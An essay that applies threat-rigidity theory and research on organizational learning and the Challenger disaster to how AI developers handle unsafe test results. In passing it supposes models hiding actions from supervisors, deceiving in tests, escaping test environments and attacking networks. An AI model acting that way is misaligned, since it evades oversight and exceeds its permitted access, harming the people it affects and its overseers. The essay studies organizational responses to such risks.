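# How AI developers respond internally to evidence that their models may be unsafe

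## What threat-rigidity theory says and what it predicts for an AI developer

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities. Sometimes a test goes badly, as when a model breaks into a protected computer network or hides its actions from the people supervising it. Someone at the company then has to decide whom to tell, who will choose what happens next, and whether work on the model continues in the meantime.

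The organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed threat-rigidity theory in 1981. They argued that people, groups and organizations under threat tend to take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on what they already know how to do. If AI developers behave this way, a test result showing that a model may be unsafe could leave the company less able to deal with the danger.

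The industry calls this kind of test a dangerous-capability evaluation. It checks whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. The result is often open to argument, because a model that fails a task today may manage it next month with better tools or more attempts. Several developers have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which test results require which safeguards or a pause ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). Such a policy is meant to settle some decisions before the developer is under pressure. An internal-only model is a model that a developer has trained and uses, perhaps to write its code, but has not released. A company that postpones a release may therefore still be running the model every day.

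### How a threat leads back to habit

Martins (2017), in the doctoral dissertation *Threat Rigidity*, quotes the original definition of the term, a "general tendency for individuals, groups, and organizations to behave rigidly in threatening situations". Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, define a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their own vital interests. This excludes dangers that nobody has noticed and dangers that fall only on strangers.

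In the diagram of the model that Martins redraws, a change in the environment produces a threat, which has two parallel effects. One is restriction of information, meaning that people attend to less, use fewer channels and simplify what they hear. The other is constriction of control, meaning that decisions move to fewer people, usually higher in the hierarchy. Neither has to be planned. The management writer Rita McGrath describes how this happens to a chief executive in trouble. Employees, shareholders and reporters all want answers at once, and shutting out some of the noise is a natural way to cope, but that noise may include the one message that matters.

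Under these conditions an organization reverts to its dominant response, the behaviour it has practised most. McGrath quotes the 1981 article's company examples. The Penn Central Railroad kept paying dividends until its cash flow dried up. During the oil crisis, Chrysler kept up large, efficient production runs of its least fuel-efficient cars until its inventories overflowed. The *Saturday Evening Post* kept raising its price while its circulation fell. All three companies carried on, quite competently, with a practice that had stopped working.

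The diagram then loops back. The pressure eases if the practised response reduces the threat, but if the response makes the threat worse, the pressure grows and people narrow their attention and tighten control even further.

*Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) describes a military engagement in which both effects appear. A company's commanders in Iraq mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack and interpreted conflicting reports to fit that first guess. They ordered their quick reaction force to drive straight into the ambush. They also turned down valuable help from their battalion, which Kamphuis attributes to a drive to stay in control.

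Staw and his co-authors thought that the same process occurred in individuals, groups and organizations. *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), a set of unsigned study notes on their article, lists the effects. An individual under threat focuses on the most prominent cues, relies on prior beliefs and may fail to heed warnings. Within a group, members seek consensus and the dominant ones gain influence, while ties to other groups weaken. An organization centralizes authority, formalizes its procedures and tries to cut costs, and its overloaded communication channels carry less information. At an AI developer, this might mean that a tester explains away an odd result, a product team stops talking to the safety team, or a chief executive takes over the decision on release.

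Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary that shares the original article's title, treats the parallel between a frightened person and a threatened company as well argued but not demonstrated. Staw and his two co-authors reviewed existing research and collected no data of their own. Most of their evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. The literatures they reviewed also used "threat" and "control" in overlapping but not identical senses, which they admitted made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Later tests have had mixed results.

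### When a threat loosens control instead

Threat-rigidity theory, as originally proposed, does not claim that threat always makes an organization more rigid, though it is often cited as if it did. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than four decades of work, argues that researchers have not stayed faithful to the theory's assumptions and core arguments, and asks them to clarify which kinds of threat cause rigid responses.

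According to the 1981 article, a group's response depends on where its members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to win. If they blame outsiders and expect to win, the article predicts that they will draw together, support their leader and press one another to agree. They will also ignore unusual solutions and play down the people who propose them. But if they blame their own failings or expect to lose, cohesion will fall, the leader's position will weaken, members will dissent openly and control will loosen. Ma, Ge and Wang (2021), in *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Adaptive Firm Performance*, describe the same two branches and add that the loosening may bring a management team new information.

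Expectations of winning can also change as a crisis deepens. Ma and colleagues reason that a team's confidence comes mainly from past success, and that few management teams have come through a severe threat, so a worse threat should leave the team less confident and less supportive of its leader. If they are right, a moderate outside threat might unite a company behind its leaders while an overwhelming one might divide it, which is nearly the opposite of what a casual reader of the theory would expect.

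The tightening branch looks much like groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way a close-knit group can come to value agreement over sound judgement. Staw and his co-authors suspected that Janis had identified the wrong cause. Every case on which Janis built the theory involved an external threat, as Psych Safety notes, and they cited an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not worsen their decisions as Janis had predicted. If an AI company's staff share a strong sense of mission, Janis's theory gives reason to worry from the start, whereas threat-rigidity theory suggests that they might argue freely for years until somebody outside began to threaten them.

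### When habit is the right answer

Rigidity can sometimes help an organization. Amabile and Conti use the 1981 article's phrase "mechanistic shift" for the combination of centralizing control, conserving resources, restricting information and relying on routine. They write that the shift can be useful when the threat arises from small, incremental changes, and the theory implies that it does damage when the change is radical. Plotnick and Turoff similarly write, in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, that learned responses sometimes work in emergency management but often fail against a threat that is large, unforeseen and new. Staw and his co-authors called the effect two-edged because it could raise an organization's chances of survival or its chances of extinction.

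An AI developer may have trouble telling which sort of change it faces, because both could produce similar test results. Suppose a new model scores somewhat higher than the previous one on a hacking test. A familiar remedy is to train the model to refuse hacking requests, add a filter to detect them, test again and release. That will probably be enough if the new model is only a slightly better version of the old one. But if the higher score reflects an ability that the old model lacked altogether, the filter may be designed to detect the wrong thing.

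Some later writers include failure in the definition of rigidity. *Resilience mechanisms at work*, a paper on how individuals cope with stress, reserves "rigidity" for habitual responses that turn out to be ineffective and calls effective ones "sustainability". If this definition were applied to companies, nobody could identify rigidity until the outcome was known, and a developer that ignored a warning and got lucky would not count as rigid. It seems better to ask first whether people under threat narrowed information and control and repeated a familiar response, and only then whether the response suited the danger.

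### When the danger is the company's own model

The theory grew out of cases in which a company faced an outside problem, such as a shortage of resources, a new competitor or a shrinking market. A dangerous AI model fits that pattern badly, because the company made it and the people it might hurt are mostly elsewhere. If a test shows that a model can attack hospitals' computers, the danger is to hospitals. The result becomes a threat in the theory's sense only when people at the company expect harm to something of their own, such as the release date, the company's reputation, its freedom from regulation or the mission they joined to pursue.

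A developer might get such a result three weeks before a planned release, when a rival has just launched a strong model and a regulator has asked for the company's safety documents. The leaders could read this situation in several ways, and the theory gives a different prediction for each.

The company's leaders might see the rival and the regulator as the threat and expect to beat both. They would then treat the test result mainly as something that could delay the launch or leak. In this case, the theory predicts tightening. A few executives would take over the decision, fewer people would see the test report, and staff would feel pressure to stand together. The dominant response of a company that has grown by releasing models is presumably to release the next one, perhaps with a quick fix.

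Or leaders might conclude that the company's own methods had failed, because its training produced a model it did not understand or its earlier tests missed a problem they should have caught. The theory then predicts the reverse. Researchers would challenge the leadership, managers would find it harder to keep to a common position, and information once kept within one team would begin to circulate. The theory predicts much the same if leaders blame outsiders but expect to lose, for example because they think they cannot catch a rival. Looser control does not guarantee safety, since a company may hear every warning and still be unable to agree on how to respond.

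The leaders may also see no threat at all. They may think the test was unrealistic, or they may have seen similar results before that led to no harm. The release still goes ahead, but threat rigidity does not explain it. A better candidate is normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign as normal because it did no harm earlier. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because the company carries on as before in both cases. The remedies differ because a stronger warning may be necessary when people feel no threat, but may make people who already feel threatened more rigid.

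People in a large company will seldom agree on whether a threat is internal or external, because the answer depends on their point of view. Ma and colleagues, who study top management teams, treat conflict within the team as an internal threat and events outside it as external. By that standard, executives could see a dangerous model as an external problem caused by the research department, even though everyone involved works for the same company. The safety researchers may meanwhile blame the executives' schedule. Each group would then become more united against the other, and the ties between them would weaken. The company could have central control at the top and open dissent below at the same time.

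A critic would see this as a serious weakness, because a theory that fits both obedience and revolt could explain any outcome after the event. It makes a testable prediction only if researchers can establish how leaders interpreted the threat from separate evidence, such as messages, minutes or testimony from the time, rather than from what the leaders did next. Without such evidence, a case may be consistent with the theory but can hardly confirm it.

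### Questions for comparing one organization with another

Comparing an AI company with, say, a space agency or a nuclear power plant requires the same facts about each. The table lists five questions, with the answers that would fit the tightening branch of the theory and those that would count against it.

| Question | Fits the tightening branch | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence arrived, and who received it? | A specific warning reached the leaders, or reached staff who could have passed it on | Nobody had usable evidence at the time |
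| Did leaders see a threat, to what, and from where? | They saw outsiders threatening the company's interests and expected to prevail | They saw no threat, blamed the company's own failings or expected to lose |
| Where did decisions move? | To fewer people, usually higher up | Nowhere, or towards the people who knew most about the danger |
| Did information flow less or more? | Leaders consulted fewer sources, and doubts dropped out of reports | Leaders asked for new tests, outside opinions and bad news |
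| Did resources, routines or neither change? | Neither changed, or money and staff moved while the work went on as before | People began to do the work differently |

Company announcements tend to conflate two kinds of rigidity. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where money, staff and computing power go. Routine rigidity is a failure to change how people do the work, even when the resources have moved. Threats may be quite effective at reducing resource rigidity. McGrath mentions research suggesting that leaders sometimes cannot free up critical resources until they have named a threat. But a developer that doubles its safety staff and still gives them the same few days to test each model has not changed its routine.

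Answering any of the five questions requires comparing how the developer works now with how it worked before the threat. If the chief executive always decided on releases, their deciding on this one is not evidence that the threat had an effect.

### Why secrecy and central control prove little by themselves

Suppose a model under test has escaped its test environment and is attacking another company's computers. One person with stop authority, the recognized right to halt an activity without prior approval, should shut the model down immediately and discuss it afterwards, rather than wait for a committee. Concentrating control in one person is the right response in this case.

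Secrecy can be just as reasonable. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network may show others how to do it again, so a company has good reason to limit who reads it until the flaw is fixed. Martins observes that organizations in crises generally restrict information partly because widely shared information may leak, and that even well-planned openness with employees can backfire if they take it as a sign of impending disaster. A company can also use the same concern as an excuse, and an outsider who sees only that the company has gone quiet cannot tell whether the concern is the real reason.

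The details of the restriction are better evidence. These include whether the company wrote the emergency rule before or during the emergency, whether the rule lapsed when the danger passed, and who lost access. A rule that keeps attack instructions from the sales department protects security, but one that keeps test results from safety researchers who object to the release is hard to defend on security grounds. A developer may also keep information from the public without restricting it much among its decision-makers, for example by telling the public nothing for a month while its executives hear from every tester who has doubts.

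Centralizing control is most worrying when it gives decisions to people who lack the knowledge to make them. Kamphuis warns that this happens when a threat pulls authority back to the top of a military unit that normally shares information and decision rights widely. He thinks such a unit ends up worse off than if it had been centralized all along. An AI developer may have the same problem, because the people who best understand what a new model can do are often those who have spent the past weeks testing it. The company loses little by moving a decision up to executives if the testers are involved in making it, but the problem Kamphuis describes could arise if the testers only learn of the decision from an announcement.

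## What studies of threatened groups and organizations have found

Threat rigidity theory is often cited but has rarely been tested directly. Martins, whose dissertation includes one such test, describes very few earlier attempts, with mixed results overall. The results are mixed partly because the theory's two main predictions, restriction of information and constriction of control, have not received equal support.

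In one of the earliest tests, *Group Decision Making under Threat* (1985), Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly studied 24 groups in a management simulation called Tycoon. Threatened groups processed less information, as the theory predicts, but influence did not become concentrated in fewer members. The 1981 model treats these two changes as parallel effects of the same cause, so finding one without the other fits the model poorly.

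An AI developer's release committee could hear from all its members and still look only at the test results it has always looked at. Someone checking whether the chief executive had taken over the decision would miss this.

### When juniors defer and leaders listen

In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) describe an experiment about control alone. They recruited 78 male students at a US Navy technical school and introduced each one to a partner over closed-circuit television. Some met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others met a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. For each of 25 slides, the student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. He gave a first answer, saw his partner's answer and then made a final choice.

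Webster was in fact a recording, and on most slides the experimenters made his answer differ from the student's. They also picked patterns so evenly matched that neither answer was better. The student had little basis for choosing except his own impression and his partner's rank.

To create a threat, the experimenters told some of the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room while they worked. They never released any gas, but warning signs and exhaust vents made the threat believable, and the students knew and disliked a similar training exercise. The experimenters also told these students that only their own final score would count for the team.

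Students who outranked Webster listened to him more under threat, the opposite of what we would expect if threat concentrates control at the top. They adopted his answer in about 27% of disagreements without the threat and about 40% with it. Among students whom Webster outranked, the rate rose from 43% to 59%. The gap between seniors and juniors barely changed, from 16 percentage points to 18. Driskell and Salas suggest that people under pressure may want either to check their judgement against somebody else's or to share the blame if things go wrong.

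Less reassuringly, the juniors deferred more under threat, which fits what researchers have seen in cockpits. Driskell and Salas describe a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer failed to take control. So a threat may make leaders more willing to hear objections but subordinates less willing to raise them. An AI executive who sincerely asks testers for their doubts before a release, and hears none, could easily take their silence for agreement.

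Training junior members to speak up may not be enough. In an older experiment that Driskell and Salas cite, lower-status group members participated somewhat more after assertiveness training, but higher-status members reacted with considerable hostility because they thought this behavior was inappropriate. Driskell and Salas conclude that any attempt to change the pattern has to involve both higher- and lower-status members.

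Other small-group studies have had mixed results. John Lanzetta found in 1955 that people in four-person groups under stress asked for one another's opinions more and competed less for leadership. Robert Hamblin found in 1958 that groups in a crisis accepted more of their leader's suggestions. The two results are compatible if leaders gain authority and consult more at the same time, as E. Paul Torrance observed in military teams.

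A pair of sailors is very different from a company with thousands of employees, as Driskell and Salas acknowledge, and they suggest that size may matter. A worried leader in a pair has to use the partner's information because there is no other source, whereas the head of a large organization has many sources and can rely on only a few trusted ones. Judging the checkerboard slides well also could not have kept the tear gas out of the room, and people may behave differently in an emergency that they can end by making the right decision.

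Threat-rigidity theory and groupthink disagree about whether threat or cohesion makes groups perform worse. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports a simulation of conflict between groups that bears on this question. Groups solved problems less effectively after large increases in perceived threat, whether their cohesion had risen or stayed the same. Groups whose cohesion was high and still rising also got worse, whatever happened to the threat. Threat and cohesion therefore each seem able to do harm without the other. If so, open argument in a close-knit AI company may fade before any outside threat appears, although the 1981 article might suggest that it would last until then.

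### What threat does to individual judgement

Staw and his co-authors expected threatened individuals to fall back on familiar choices. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, found nearly the reverse. Earlier experiments had often used threat only as a distraction, so Laycock built a virtual world that tied the threat directly to the decisions people had to make. Threatened participants took longer to improve and still scored lower in the final trials, but they responded more to short-term rewards and were less likely to persist with a given choice.

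A further experiment used a reversal-learning task, in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best and the best option later changes. Researchers usually describe such learning with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, determines how much one result changes a person's estimate of an option. Suppose somebody expects an option to give 50 points and it gives 100. With a learning rate of 0.2 the new estimate is 60, and with a rate of 0.6 it is 80. The inverse temperature describes how consistently the person picks the option they rate highest. When it is zero, they choose at random.

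Under threat, people revised their beliefs faster and acted on them more firmly. This helps when circumstances have changed but hurts when the last result was a fluke. Laycock concludes that the effect of threat on performance depends on the context. If managers at an AI developer reacted this way, they might run a safety programme badly by changing plans too readily rather than by being rigid. For example, they might drop a planned safeguard after one reassuring test and bring it back after one alarming test.

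Laycock also studied the fear of being judged, in military personnel and civilians. People who worried about negative evaluation were less motivated to engage with complex problems, and being evaluated during real military training seemed to make this worse. Training meant to help people improve, rather than to grade them, could reduce the problem. Fear of judgment may be closer than physical danger to what people face in an AI company, since a tester who reports an awkward result mostly risks their reputation.

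A much larger experiment, *Language Speaks Louder Than Performance* (2026), compared 11 ways of making people feel threatened, with 2,708 participants. None of the threats significantly impaired performance on cognitive tasks. One of the researchers explains in Psychology Today's *Threat Isn't One Thing* that they preregistered the study, committing to a plan in advance. This makes it harder to attribute the result to selective analysis.

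Participants who imagined a future damaged by climate change used more analytical language, while those who imagined catching a dangerous disease used less. Psychology Today describes the climate texts as longer chains of connected sentences and the illness texts as shorter and more emotional. The effect of a threat evidently depends on its content, which a theory that treats all threats alike will miss.

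But four sentences about an imaginary future are a mild threat. Nobody's job or company depended on the outcome, whereas the 1981 theory concerns harm to people's own vital interests. The study is good evidence against the broad claim that any thought of danger makes people reason badly, though it is much weaker evidence about how an executive who might lose a product launch would reason.

### Whole organizations under threat

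In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), Prithviraj Chattopadhyay, William Glick and George Huber tested threat-rigidity theory on organizations' actions. They distinguished two meanings of "threat", a likely loss and a loss of control. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people will often gamble to avoid a loss. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that a loss of control will make people cautious. An executive can face both at once, for example when a rival is taking the company's customers and a regulator is about to restrict its products.

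Threats had the effects that earlier work had predicted, though some of them varied with the characteristics of the organization. Opportunities did not have their predicted effects. These findings are among the better evidence for the theory because they concern what organizations did rather than how students felt. They also mean that two companies can react differently to the same warning largely because the companies themselves differ.

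*Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) also lends some support to the idea of a dominant response. It proposes that organizations meet familiar threats with sets of responses they already have, which they use in a predictable order. An AI developer might first add a filter, then train the model further, then delay its release, and only near the end, if at all, halt the model's internal use. If the order is fixed, leaders will take drastic steps only after mild ones have failed, however serious the first warning was.

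Martins used questionnaires to test whether rigidity affects a company's market orientation, roughly its habit of gathering information about customers and competitors and acting on it. In the statistical model Martins fitted to the answers, rigidity did affect market orientation, and a company's reputation and its way of responding to crises affected its rigidity. But the answers only show what people believe about their company, and someone who is unhappy at work may call it both rigid and out of touch with its customers.

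In a 2025 review in the *Journal of Management*, DeBode and colleagues found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions. They call for studies that track rigidity over time and across individuals, groups and organizations, and for research on when the theory holds and when rigidity is appropriate. These basic questions remain open more than four decades after the theory was proposed. The theory is a reasonable source of questions about AI developers, but nobody can use it to calculate how likely a company is to become rigid.

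### How newspapers spent more and changed little

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) is probably the most useful study for understanding a technology company. Gilbert examined how eight newspaper organizations responded to digital media. The usual reading of threat-rigidity theory predicts that a newspaper that felt threatened by the internet would stick to print and underfund its website, while the opposite reading predicts that fear would push it to change.

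Gilbert found that a strong sense of threat reduced newspapers' resource rigidity but increased their routine rigidity. Newspapers that had been slow to put money into digital ventures began to invest in them, but they ran their websites much like print newspapers, with the same habits and business assumptions.

The fear kept routines unchanged in three ways. Managers of the parent newspaper tightened their control over the new venture. People experimented less, because a large and urgent commitment left little room for small trials that might fail. Managers also focused on the resources they already had, so they asked how the internet could serve the existing newspaper and were slow to ask what else it might be good for.

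The money was part of the problem, because a company frightened into spending a lot at once has to decide what to buy before it has learned what works, and it tends to buy more of what it already knows.

Something similar could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose that tests show a new model breaking into well-defended networks, and the results alarm the board. Within a month the company has greatly increased its safety resources, with a larger budget, more testers and more computing power for them. But the chief executive now supervises the safety programme personally, and commits most of the new money to a bigger version of the existing hacking test, because that test is ready and the board wants to see progress.

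The release process may stay the same even with extra testers. The product team still sets the launch date months ahead, and testers still receive the model only when it is finished. Their report is longer, but it goes to the same committee, which has never postponed a release, at a stage when acting on it would be most disruptive. Employees use the model internally throughout, because the process covers only public release.

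An outsider could look for changes that money alone does not bring. For example, the company might give testers access to a model while it is still in training, write down in advance which results would change the launch date, or extend its review to cover internal use. Headcount and budget figures are easier to announce, but they are almost useless as evidence of such changes.

Gilbert also found that some newspapers avoided this pattern. It helped to bring outsiders into decisions about the new venture, separate it from the parent newspaper, and let its managers treat digital media as an opportunity. The parent company could then fund the venture in response to the threat without letting the threat determine how the venture operated.

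This advice is harder to apply to AI developers. A newspaper could put its website in another building and let it find new customers, but a safety team that works apart from the people who train and release models may lose its influence over them. It is also unclear how to present a dangerous model as an opportunity without encouraging people to sell it. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber did not find the predicted effects of opportunities, which is another reason for caution about changing the framing. Gilbert's sample of eight newspapers was enough to trace how the process worked, but too small to show how common it is.

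### When poor results lead to change

Performance-feedback theory, the main rival to threat-rigidity theory, predicts that bad news makes organizations change. It goes back to Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, managers aim for a target, or aspiration level, rather than the best possible result. They base the target on the company's past results and on those of similar companies. While results stay above the target, managers mostly leave things alone. When results fall below it, they start looking for a cause and a remedy, a process Cyert and March called problemistic search.

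Researchers often calculate the part of the target that comes from the company's own past as a running average:

this year's target = w × last year's target + (1 − w) × last year's result

The weight w, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly expectations adjust. If a company has a weight of 0.5, a target of 100 and a result of 60 every year, its target falls to 80 the next year, then 70, then 65. The shortfall shrinks from 40 to 5 in three years although results haven't improved, and poor results prompt a search only while people still expect better ones.

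How an AI developer responds to a test result depends heavily on whether its leaders consider the result poor. A model that scores higher than its predecessor on a hacking test has, in one sense, performed well, and it may also write better code and sell better. Under performance-feedback theory, the company's leaders have no reason to look for a remedy unless they also have a safety target and the model has missed it. A frontier safety framework can set such a target, as long as the company does not relax it whenever a new model falls short.

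There is far more evidence on this theory than on threat rigidity, but it is also inconsistent. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a meta-analysis of 113 empirical studies, starts from the premise that many of the conflicts disappear once researchers distinguish between kinds of feedback, kinds of action and the circumstances of the organization. A company may react differently to falling short of its own past performance than to falling behind its rivals, and a shortfall that leads it to spend more on research may not lead it to change strategy. Findings on threat rigidity depend on similar distinctions, as Gilbert's study of newspapers shows.

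Several researchers have tried to reconcile the two theories. In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992), March and Zur Shapira suggested that managers' willingness to take risks depends on what they are focused on. Managers who have narrowly missed a target focus on reaching it and will take risks to do so, while those whose company is close to collapse focus on survival, which can make them cautious. On this view, the two theories apply to companies in different degrees of trouble. A well-funded AI developer that misses a safety target might look for new methods, while one that is running out of money might keep doing what has attracted customers before.

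In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) consider how decision makers respond when an outside change could make their organization gain or lose legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the people whose approval it needs. If the change is ambiguous, they argue, decision makers will separate what the organization does from what it displays, so that one can change while the other stays the same. An AI developer might publish a new safety policy and appoint an advisory board while training and releasing models as before. It could also quietly tighten its testing while telling customers that nothing has changed.

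George and colleagues do not test their argument, but it matters to anyone who studies AI companies from outside, because most of what outsiders see is what a company chooses to display. An announcement after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the company has changed, and the lack of one is not strong evidence that it has stayed rigid.

### What organizations learn from accidents

Accident inquiries start from a failure, so they can describe in detail how people missed a warning, but they rarely mention the organizations that received a similar warning and dealt with it. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by counting what happened across a whole industry.

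In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined whether an organization's chance of a failed orbital rocket launch fell as it accumulated successes, failures or both. The launch industry is unusually convenient to study because its records go back to 1957 and a failed launch is hard to hide. They found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure and the organization's earlier experience affected how much it learned.

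On average, organizations got better after a launch failure, even though such a failure threatens budgets, contracts and careers. This counts against a simple version of threat rigidity. But some organizations may have become rigid while others improved, and those that coped worst may have stopped launching rockets, which would leave the better learners in the data.

AI developers also have a harder time than launch organizations in recognizing failure. Everyone involved in a launch knows the same day if the rocket has failed to reach orbit, but if a model behaves deceptively in one test out of a thousand, people can argue for weeks about whether that was a failure.

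In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan used data on US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They compared airlines whose accidents and lesser incidents had varied causes with airlines whose errors kept having similar ones. Varied causes generally led to lower accident rates later. Haunschild and Sullivan's explanation is that people search more widely when the causes are mixed, but may settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, after a run of similar events.

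The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, which had a narrower range of operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. If large AI developers resemble the generalists, they may depend on hearing about one another's incidents, and a company that keeps its own incidents secret deprives both its competitors and the public of lessons. The comparison is only suggestive, but other organizations are surely tempted to settle for one cause too. A developer that classifies every incident as "user misuse" will probably learn little about its models.

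### Why near misses teach less

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Safety specialists value near misses because people can learn from them without anyone being harmed, though people may not learn from them.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed, so they were judging the outcome rather than the decisions the manager controlled.

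Dillon and Tinsley also found that knowing about near misses made people take more risks. In a simulation, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through bad weather or wait. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more willing to drive and less afraid of the danger, even though they had more information about it. This effect can occur without any threat to the people involved, and it may be one way in which normalization of deviance begins.

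Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley then looked for the same pattern in real companies, in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They used US airline data from 1990 to 2007 and a method that in effect compares each airline with itself at other times, so that lasting differences between airlines do not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with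 no clear sign of danger.

This result is discouraging for AI developers because many of the warnings they have received so far are easy to dismiss. Suppose a model escapes its test environment, explores a network and does no damage. One engineer may write that the model escaped but caused no harm, and another that only the model's own behaviour prevented an attack. Both reports are accurate, but the experiments on near misses suggest that the second is more likely to prompt someone to fix the test environment.

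## NASA before the loss of Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two Space Shuttles, 17 years apart, to faults that its engineers had seen on earlier flights. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas leaked through a joint in its right-hand rocket booster. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. Each accident killed seven astronauts. Investigators collected memos, minutes and testimony, so there is better evidence than usual of what managers thought the threat was.

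### How damaged seals became acceptable

The Shuttle's boosters came in steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings.

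Some engineers distrusted the booster joint before the Shuttle flew. A 1977 test showed that it opened slightly under pressure, though its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, recommended a redesign and drafted a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to it. After flights began, some of the joint's O-rings came back damaged.

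| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Did not raise it at the senior review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had blown past first rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" and kept flying |
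| 51-B, April 1985 | One first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Imposed a formal bar on launching, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 limit left a margin of about 5% between the worst damage Thiokol thought possible and the damage an O-ring had survived in a test. A year later, an O-ring suffered nearly twice the damage Thiokol had thought possible. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed the launch constraint that followed and also signed the waivers. He told the Commission that a constraint required him to address the problem at each flight review, which is a much weaker requirement than fixing it.

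One of the remedies probably made the damage more common. Technicians checked each joint for leaks by pumping air into it, and they raised the pressure to make sure that the first ring was sealing. The extra pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas later came through the holes. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about the connection, but they cared more about knowing that the ring was in place than about finding it clean afterwards.

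The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalization of deviance. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA and Thiokol mostly followed the rules, and each decision to accept a little more damage looked reasonable compared with the one before. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was harsher and called it "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe landing became a reason to lower the standard. Each of these flights also counted as a success, and Madsen and Desai's launch statistics suggest that organizations learn little from success.

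Warnings also lost detail on their way to senior managers. After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. The version that reached NASA headquarters was a single chart that did not mention temperature. Senior managers never learned of the launch constraint. The Rogers Commission found that a 1983 rule change had ended the routine reporting of flight-safety problems from Marshall to the Shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The official responsible said the aim was to streamline the system. Much of the paperwork still described the joint as having a working backup years after NASA had formally decided that it could not rely on one.

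Thiokol set up a task force on the seals in August 1985. Eight to ten engineers were really committed to it, and in October one of them, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with the word "HELP!" In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the seals. The engineer Brian Russell told the Commission that he had proposed this because he was asked to.

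### The night before Challenger's launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. That evening they told Marshall's managers by teleconference that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

Thiokol's engineers reasoned that cold would stiffen the rubber rings, which have to spring into the widening gap within a fraction of a second of ignition. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

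Someone on the call found a weak point in the argument. A flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind an O-ring. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was far worse, but he could not quantify the risk.

NASA's own records held a better answer, but before the launch managers compared only the damaged flights, which were scattered across the temperature range with no obvious pattern. Nobody compared these with the undamaged flights until the Rogers Commission did so after the accident. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had damage in the main joints, as did all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

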